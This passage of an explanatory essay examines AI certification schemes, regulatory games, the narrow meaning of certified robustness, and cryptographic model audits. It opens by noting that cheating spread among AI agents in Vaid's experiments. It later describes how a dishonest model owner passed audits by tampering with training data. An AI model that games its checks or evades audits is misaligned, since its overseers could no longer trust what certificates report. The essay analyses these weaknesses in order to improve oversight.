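The last proof depends on partitioning, the use of barriers to prevent a faulty program from using another program's memory or processor time. AI agents often lack such barriers. In Vaid's experiments, cheating spread because agents could read each other's work, and a record of permitted tool calls would not necessarily have stopped it.

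Since 2004, the US aviation regulator has allowed suppliers to reuse accepted evidence about some software components, such as operating systems. The aircraft maker still has to show that the component is safe where it is installed. The AI Act leaves aviation's approval procedures in place, so the taxiing network would need approval as part of an aircraft.

| Scheme | What someone examines | Who is responsible for the whole | What requires a new check |
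|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's procedures | Nobody, for any particular system | Regular audits, with renewal usually after three years |
| AI Act, for hiring software | One system against all the requirements | The provider | A change that may affect compliance |
| Common Criteria, for joined products | Two evaluated products and how they interact | The developer of the combination, with outside evaluators | A change that could affect security |
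| ISO 26262, for a part designed in advance | The part, under stated assumptions | The carmaker | A false assumption, or a change to the part or vehicle |
| Aviation | The aircraft design, including its software | The aircraft maker, with the authority's approval | A change to the approved design |

In the last three rows, someone who knows the complete design must check how the parts fit together. This makes the schemes expensive, but component certificates are still useful. A carmaker that trusts the analysis of a chip's internals can concentrate on the chip's assumptions and connections.

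### Two regulators and one model

Different authorities may set limits for the same system without checking whether they are compatible. In the EU, for example, one authority may enforce the AI Act while another enforces privacy law. *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Yaghini, Liu and colleagues, 2024) models such a situation as a game with three players. A fairness regulator sets the largest acceptable gap between groups, a privacy regulator sets the largest acceptable ε, and a company that cares only about accuracy and fines builds the model.

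Each fine grows in proportion to how far the model exceeds the limit. If g is the measured fairness gap and γ is the limit, the company's loss is

> error rate + w × max(0, g − γ) + a similar term for privacy

where w reflects the size of the fine and how much it matters to the company. Suppose that exceeding the fairness limit by 0.02 would cut the error rate by one percentage point, or 0.01. The company gains from breaking the rule if w is below 0.5, and loses if w is above it. A fine that is too small becomes a cost of doing business, while a very large one may persuade the company not to build the model at all.

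Yaghini and colleagues simulated the game with models that classified photographs and handwritten digits. Without fines, the company ended up breaking the fairness limit or the privacy limit in all four versions, as expected of a company that cares only about accuracy. One version shows why separate checks can mislead. The model became fairer than the regulator required but broke the privacy limit, so a regulator checking only fairness would have found no problem.

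The order of moves also mattered. In a task classifying people's gender from photographs, the company either chose its model first or waited for the regulators to announce their limits. When it went first, its models were about 5 percentage points more accurate, but ε was 4 higher on average. That increase makes the maximum factor by which one person's record can change the probability of an outcome about 55 times larger. The fairness gap grew by only 0.02, so going first mainly weakened privacy.

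The advice to set limits early is reasonable, but the simulation makes the regulators' job look easier than it is. In it, they can estimate which combinations of accuracy, fairness and privacy are achievable by training their own models on similar data, which is realistic for small image classifiers but much less so for a language model that only a few companies can afford to train. Regulators also need to know the true ε, and the experiment with near-duplicate pictures showed that a correct proof about training may not cover a privacy leak from data cleaning.

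### Certificates that cover less than their names suggest

Even a perfect combination of certificates is only as good as the claims it contains, and some claims are much narrower than the property they are named after. For example, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people may take "certified robustness" as proof that a model is secure, when it shows only that small changes to an input will not change the model's answer.

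One common method, randomised smoothing, classifies many copies of a picture with different random noise and chooses the most frequent answer. Let p₁ be the share of copies with that answer, p₂ the share with the second most frequent answer, and σ the amount of noise. No alteration to the picture smaller than

> r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can change the chosen answer. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, and r measures the combined size of the changes to all the pixels. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90 and 10 per cent, r is about 0.64. In practice, the program uses cautious estimates of the shares.

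The formula does not depend on whether the answer is correct. Cullen and colleagues imagine a classifier that ignores the picture and gives the same answer three quarters of the time. If it gives one other answer the rest of the time, the formula yields r = 0.34 for every picture. A classifier that labels every picture a cat would therefore have a valid robustness certificate for each photograph of a dog.

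The certificate also doesn't show whether an attacker has already altered the picture. If an altered picture produces a wrong but stable answer, the method certifies the wrong answer. Attackers who can see the certificates may use them to help find alterations that work. A limit on changes to pixel values usually doesn't cover a small rotation, which changes many pixels at once.

Cullen and colleagues conclude that current certificates may provide more "security theater" than security. That is a fair warning about how vendors might advertise certificates, but they can still be useful in an audit. An auditor who has unaltered pictures with known correct labels can count how many the model classifies both correctly and with a large enough r. For those pictures, the certificate guarantees that no alteration within the limit will change the model's answer. It does not show whether a user should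 believe the model's answer about a new picture from an unknown source.

A second problem is that the data used in an audit can differ from the data a system receives later. Cryptography lets auditors check a model that its owner wants to keep secret. The owner seals the model with a commitment, so that it can't swap the model later. It then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows, for example, that the sealed model classifies at least 99 per cent of a dataset correctly, without revealing anything else about the model.

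*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a dishonest owner who sees the audit data beforehand can pass such an audit with a bad model. In one experiment, the certified model was more than 99 per cent accurate on the audit data but less than 30 per cent accurate on new data of the same kind. The owner did this by tampering with the training data, so even proof that it had followed the correct training procedure would not have exposed the problem. Similar attacks worked on audits of fairness and differential privacy.

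In these cases, the cryptographic proof correctly established how the sealed model performed on one dataset, but people would read the certificate as a claim about how it performs in use. Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published audit methods and found six at least partly vulnerable. Some of the six were described too vaguely for a firm verdict, but the descriptions suggested that the auditor would use public data.

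In principle, this can be fixed if the owner seals the model before seeing the test data and the auditor chooses data that are independent of the model and its training. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, then limits the error in the measured accuracy. With 10,000 independent examples, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the true accuracy is no more than 1.2 percentage points below the measured figure. The calculation fails if the owner has tuned the model to those examples.

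An auditor can't safely reuse the same examples once an owner has learned much about them, which makes certificates more expensive. The same problem could affect the hospital's fairness certificate, which rests on scores for 10,000 past applications. If the vendor used those applications to develop the model, the result could be too favourable even if nobody meant to cheat.

### The argument for independent certification

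Papakonstantinou and colleagues want independent certifiers to judge deployed AI systems by their effects on people. They argue that buyers now cannot reliably tell which developers are careful. If every vendor claims to be responsible, buyers discount all such claims, and companies that spend money on safety get little in return. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the American term for a bad used car.

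Voluntary disclosure may not solve this, because a company that publishes its system's weaknesses gives useful information to competitors and to people who want to sue it. A certifier could examine the weaknesses in confidence and publish only the result. Papakonstantinou and colleagues also cite a survey of 56 venture-capital investors, in which 73 per cent thought that companies with better practices would probably do better financially, but only 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The sample is small, but it fits the argument that investors would value a trustworthy outside judgment.

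Independent assessment would fix a weakness in the AI Act's treatment of hiring software, where the vendor assesses its own product. But an honest outside auditor is not enough. In the cryptographic audits, independent auditors certified a bad model because they relied on data that were not independent of the owner. A single trust mark could also bring back the problem of the four headings if buyers saw the mark but not the conditions behind it.

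Judging a system by its effects avoids some of these problems, because the effects depend on the whole system and the people who use it, but it is slow and sometimes difficult. To find out whether the hiring assistant picks good nurses, a certifier would need to follow the people it recommended, perhaps for a year. The hospital would have no such record for the applicants it rejected, some of whom might have been better. By the time the results arrived, the vendor might have replaced release 3 with release 6.
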